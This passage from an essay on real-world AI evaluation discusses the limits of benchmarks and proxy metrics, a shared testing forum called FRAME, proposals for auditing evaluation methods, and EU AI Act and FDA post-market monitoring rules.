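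Both shortcuts depend on the slower method. Mondal and Bhardwaj say that companies must check the simulators and quick metrics against data from real deployments before relying on them. The metrics are therefore surrogates and have the weaknesses of surrogates, and there will be no data to check them against until some companies have finished long studies.

### Objections and replies

Mondal and Bhardwaj welcome harder benchmarks with questions that models haven't seen in training, but disagree with some researchers that these would be enough. They argue that making a benchmark harder doesn't make health-care cost a measure of illness, and that a fixed test can't track a person's skills over time. The point about time is decisive, because a test that only a model takes contains no information about the model's users. The point about illness applies to harder benchmarks but not to more valid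 ones. FrontierCode, for example, got closer than SWE-bench to what maintainers want by changing what it measured.

Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that the harms in their 28 cases far outweigh the cost of an evaluation. But they chose those cases because the systems had failed, so the comparison leaves out rollouts that would have gone well without one. A company needs to know how often rollouts fail and how often a study would prevent the failure. Suppose a study costs $200,000, a bad rollout costs $2 million, and the study would prevent half of all bad rollouts. If one rollout in 20 is bad, the study prevents $50,000 in losses on average, which is less than it costs. If one in four is bad, it prevents $250,000 and is worth running. Their argument is therefore good for a hospital's sepsis model and weak for a tool that tidies up meeting notes. They partly accept this, since they limit their claim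 to systems with non-trivial consequences.

Critics may also say that choosing the groups, constructs and mechanisms is too subjective. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer that benchmark designers make the same choices without stating them, and that registering the choices in advance lets others inspect them. This is mostly right, but registration can only prove that a company chose its indicators before seeing the results, not that the indicators are good. Someone without a stake in the product should therefore review the plan before the rollout begins.

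Another objection is that companies can monitor a system after release and fix whatever goes wrong. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that by then the harm has begun, and that monitoring may reveal a failure without showing whether the model, clinicians' use of it or the local workflow caused it. Evidence on deployed risk models supports them, since a hospital's own records can make a useful model appear to exaggerate risk. But a study before release may be too small to link a rare harm to the AI, so evaluators need both studies before release and monitoring afterward.

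Mondal and Bhardwaj take most seriously the objection that simulated users repeat the original problem. A language model that imitates a junior developer is one more proxy, and it may share the blind spots of the AI it is testing. They reply that simulators should only suggest which harms to look for, and that a company must never approve a system based on a simulation alone. This limit is sensible, but it weakens their answer on cost, which relied on simulators to compress months of fieldwork into days. If a simulation can't show whether juniors lose skill, the company still has to run the long study.

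### When the model changes before the study ends

Developers may also replace a model before anyone has finished studying it. The tools in METR's 2025 trial, for example, are already out of date. Mondal and Bhardwaj treat the speed of development mainly as a problem of cost, but a larger budget can't shorten a study that has to run for a year.

A company can partly avoid the problem by studying the policy of providing an assistant instead of a particular model. It could randomly give some teams whatever assistant it currently provides, upgrades included, and compare them with teams that have none. The company would learn whether to keep paying for an assistant, which is the decision it faces, though not which version had which effect. It could also give the assistant to a new group of engineers each time the model changes, much as Google showed its new advertisements to a fresh sample of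 people each day. Comparing new users with long-standing ones would help separate the effects of the latest version from those of long use.

Findings about why an effect occurs should also outlast findings about how large it is. The gap in the fraction experiments, for example, didn't come from the AI's mistakes, so a more accurate model might not close it. The gap probably won't stay at 6 points, but evaluators can still use a study of an old model to decide what to test in a new one.

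### FRAME and the testing of AI in use

Organisations could also share the cost of testing. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. FRAME plans to run large tests that many organisations can use, so that a school or transport company doesn't have to build its own laboratory. Sponsors can pay for studies and pose questions, but they don't control the methods or what FRAME publishes.

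In FRAME's "testing sandbox", thousands of people work through realistic tasks remotely with commercial AI systems. The software logs whether they use the AI, how many steps they take, and whether they override it or go back to their old way of working. Participants also describe what they did with the AI's answers. Automated scripts run the same tasks without people. A transport company could compare the two sets of results to learn which parts of routing and customer notification are safe to automate and which still need a dispatcher.

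A "metrics hub" then turns the records into six families of indicators:

- how much people use the system
- how they work with it, including errors and rework
- whether it works equally well for different groups
- early signs of harm
- value to the organisation
- long-term effects on culture and society

This should help against proxy displacement. Schwartz and Waters point out that a correct answer can still take up time if someone has to check or redo it, and FRAME would record that work. FRAME is less able to measure what the AI contributed, because the sandbox tests people with AI and the AI alone, but not people without AI. Participants' own accounts can't replace that comparison, since the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Schwartz and Waters mention quasi-experimental designs, so FRAME may add a comparison group later.

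FRAME's solution to temporal collapse is also incomplete. Its planned repeated studies with long-standing panels could show people relying more and more on an AI. But FRAME scores the AI systems and doesn't directly measure individual participants, and detecting a loss of skill would require testing people without the AI. Schwartz and Waters consider it unethical to study severe emotional dependence directly, so they would use safer scenarios as proxies, though they warn that unvalidated proxies mislead. They have not yet published formulas for the six families, and the white paper reports no trial results.

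### Oversight that checks its own instruments

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that regulators should examine their measures of AI as carefully as they examine the AI. It uses the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred images after its launch in 1990. Engineers had tested the mirror before launch, but their testing equipment was badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

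One proposal is an oversight body whose main job is to check evaluations. Every major evaluation framework would carry a sunset clause, making it invalid after a set period unless someone showed that it still worked. Several evaluators with different incentives would use several metrics, because a single combined score can hide an improvement in one quality and a decline in another. The body would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the ceiling, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains without matching real-world gains.

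OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after its release because of flawed tests and memorised answers. A sunset clause might have prompted an independent audit sooner.

Gasser and colleagues consider the decay of metrics inevitable under enough pressure, but the evidence for Goodhart's law doesn't support a claim that strong. Their proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because a metric that might have failed is worth rechecking. Doing so is harder, because the only way to find out that benchmark gains aren't helping people is to measure whether people are better off. Yet a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Gasser and colleagues cite, found monitoring after deployment underdeveloped. Their oversight body would therefore need the kind of evidence that SCU-GenEval and FRAME are meant to produce.

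Its reviews would also have to check whether a metric ever measured the intended benefit. The American health-care algorithm predicted cost well, so a review that checked only whether it still predicted cost would have renewed it.

Gasser and colleagues offer the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) "predetermined change control plans" as one existing example of oversight that revises itself. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify an AI device and test the changes. The example doesn't really fit, because the plan governs changes to the device, not to how the regulator judges it. Gasser and colleagues also describe the plans as a requirement, but the FDA guidance they refer to consists of recommendations.

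### What the law requires after deployment

European law will require much more monitoring than it does today. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include some used in education, employment and credit assessment, and some AI in products such as medical devices.

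An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, postponed the main high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in education and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

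The amendment did not postpone the article on monitoring, which is in a part of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article requires providers to check for compliance with rules that do not yet apply, so it will probably have little practical effect before the new dates.

Many existing systems will be exempt even then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the requirements will cover stand-alone systems already on the market only if providers substantially modify them after the deadline, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union's amending regulation extends the exemption to new copies of an old system if its design has not changed. It also replaces a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the European Commission must include in guidance due by 2 September 2027.

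The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) already covers surveillance of medical devices after sale. The AI Act will let manufacturers add the monitoring it requires to the system they already run, provided the protection is equivalent.

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but much of what the FDA has published on monitoring AI is advice. Under its final guidance on change control plans for AI devices, published in August 2025, a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the updates described in that plan without a new application each time, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says that the device must remain safe and effective and that the guidance's recommendations are nonbinding.

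The FDA has not finished its broader guidance. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, reports that a draft recommends how manufacturers should describe their monitoring when they apply to sell an AI device. An FDA agenda lists the final version as forthcoming. The agency has also asked the public which metrics and timeframes to use for AI devices in clinical practice, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that raised monitoring again. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

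*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central way to track how they perform in use. The agency has now commissioned a system to do this.

Better monitoring should reveal devices that malfunction or become less accurate, but it may not reveal devices that work as intended and help nobody. The EU's monitoring article requires providers to check that a system still complies with the Act, but it doesn't require a comparison with people who lack the AI. The provider of a sepsis model could therefore meet the monitoring duty even if the model mainly flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A coding assistant such as DevAssist would probably not count as high-risk, so the company that bought it would have no duty under these rules to check whether its junior engineers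 were losing their skills.
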